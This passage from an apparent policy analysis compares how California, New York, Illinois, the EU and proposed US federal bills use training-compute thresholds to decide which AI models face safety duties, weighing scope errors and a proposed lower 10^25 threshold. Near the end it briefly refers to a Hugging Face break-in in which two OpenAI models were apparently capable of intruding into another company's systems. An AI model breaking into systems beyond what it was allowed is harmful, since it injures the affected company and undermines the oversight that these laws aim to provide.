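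The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main proposals:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
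- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these proposals would raise or lower the compute threshold. Baseline standards for all AI companies would make it less important, because companies that stayed below 10^26 operations would still have some duties. But the state would still need to decide which models need the most thorough testing. The standards would also cover a start-up that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, and a full independent evaluation of its product would usually be a waste of money. Training compute could still be used to make that decision, alongside other measures.

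The cap on self-improvement needs a different test, because a company could use AI to design a successor through thousands of small experiments, each far below 10^26 operations. To enforce the cap, the state would have to look at how much of a company's research is done by AI, and perhaps at the company's total compute.

Stronger duties would also make scope errors more serious. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Under a transparency law, a false positive mostly means some paperwork for a company. If the same definition also triggers independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, false positives matter much more, and so do dangerous models that the definition misses.

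The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, eight days before the state's report. The guide names the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence, with companies disclosing what they know and public bodies checking it. On that view, a false negative deprives the state of both the chance to prevent harm and the information that might have shown its definition was too narrow. The guide therefore recommends that California make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

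### How the scope tests compare

New York and Illinois followed California's definition closely, so a model's operation count has the same effect in all three states. The states differ more in what they require of developers. For example, CSIS notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. California also uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. All three states select models by compute, and none can cover a model on the basis of capability alone.

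The EU considers both compute and capability. Its compute threshold creates a presumption that a provider can rebut, and the European Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. Kumar and Manning add that the EU can raise or lower the threshold without passing a new law. Four hypothetical models show how much difference this makes.

| Model | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
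|---|---|---|
| Weak, 2 × 10^25 operations | yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | no |
| Weak, 1.2 × 10^26 operations | yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | yes |
| Among the most capable, 8 × 10^25 operations | yes | no |
| Among the most capable, 3 × 10^24 operations | only if the Commission designates it | no |

The states get the last three models wrong and have no procedure for correcting these errors. The EU gets the third model right and can correct its errors on the other three, but only if someone acts. The provider of a weak model has a good reason to come forward, but the provider of a dangerous model below the threshold does not. The Commission therefore depends on its own monitoring or its panel of scientists to notice the last model.

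Members of the US Congress have proposed federal rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan and a new SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. The revised FRONTIER Act would set a national minimum for AI legislation and add self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk. That category concerns what AI systems do, so measuring training compute could at most help decide whom to watch. If Congress adopted a federal definition of a frontier model, California's Department of Technology would have to take it into account.

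### The proposal for a threshold of 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. No American state has adopted the lower threshold, and Illinois kept 10^26 in the law it enacted in July 2026.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold of 10^25 would cover 77 models by the end of 2026, while a threshold of 10^26 would cover 24. A revenue test would remove some of these models, since Epoch AI's list includes models from start-ups such as Inflection. Some of the models added by the lower threshold would be false positives, like a present-day GPT-4, and others would be leading models that the existing threshold misses.

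The change alone would probably not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because the definition of harm would still have excluded it. Making it reportable would also have required something like OpenAI's proposal to cover security breaches during testing.

A lower threshold could also come too late. Hashim and colleagues report that Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, has promised to start working with the legislature on the November recommendations in January. But Moses explains that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to bring them into force sooner. Without that vote, a lower threshold passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, 19 months after Anthropic first asked for it. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in June 2026 would by then take about 6 × 10^24,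 which is below the new threshold. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take 2.3 × 10^25, which the new threshold would still cover.

### Which errors come from parallel inefficiency

Epoch AI's list gives a rough upper limit on how many models exceed 10^25 operations only because their developers spread training over many chips. It has numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models. If large batches had doubled every model's operation count, which is towards the high end of the earlier estimates for big runs, nine of the 25 would have stayed below the threshold with very small batches. If large batches had added only 20%, at most six would have. These models would be false positives only if they also lacked the capability of concern. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, would exceed even California's threshold without two-thirds of its operations.

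Idle chips affect only outsiders' estimates of training compute. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from its chips and the length of its training run, which required an assumption about how busy the chips were. If they were half as busy as assumed, the total would be about 1.05 × 10^25 operations, barely above the European threshold of 10^25.

The clearest false negatives come from better training methods, as with DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's leading models below 10^26 operations, and from heavier use of finished models. Parallel inefficiency has the opposite effect because it adds operations, which move a model closer to the threshold.

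The Hugging Face case doesn't yet belong to any of these groups. If OpenAI's two models took more than 10^26 operations to train, the compute threshold covered them correctly, and the gap was in the definition of a reportable incident. If they took fewer, the threshold missed models capable of breaking into another company's systems, and the most likely reason would be better algorithms.
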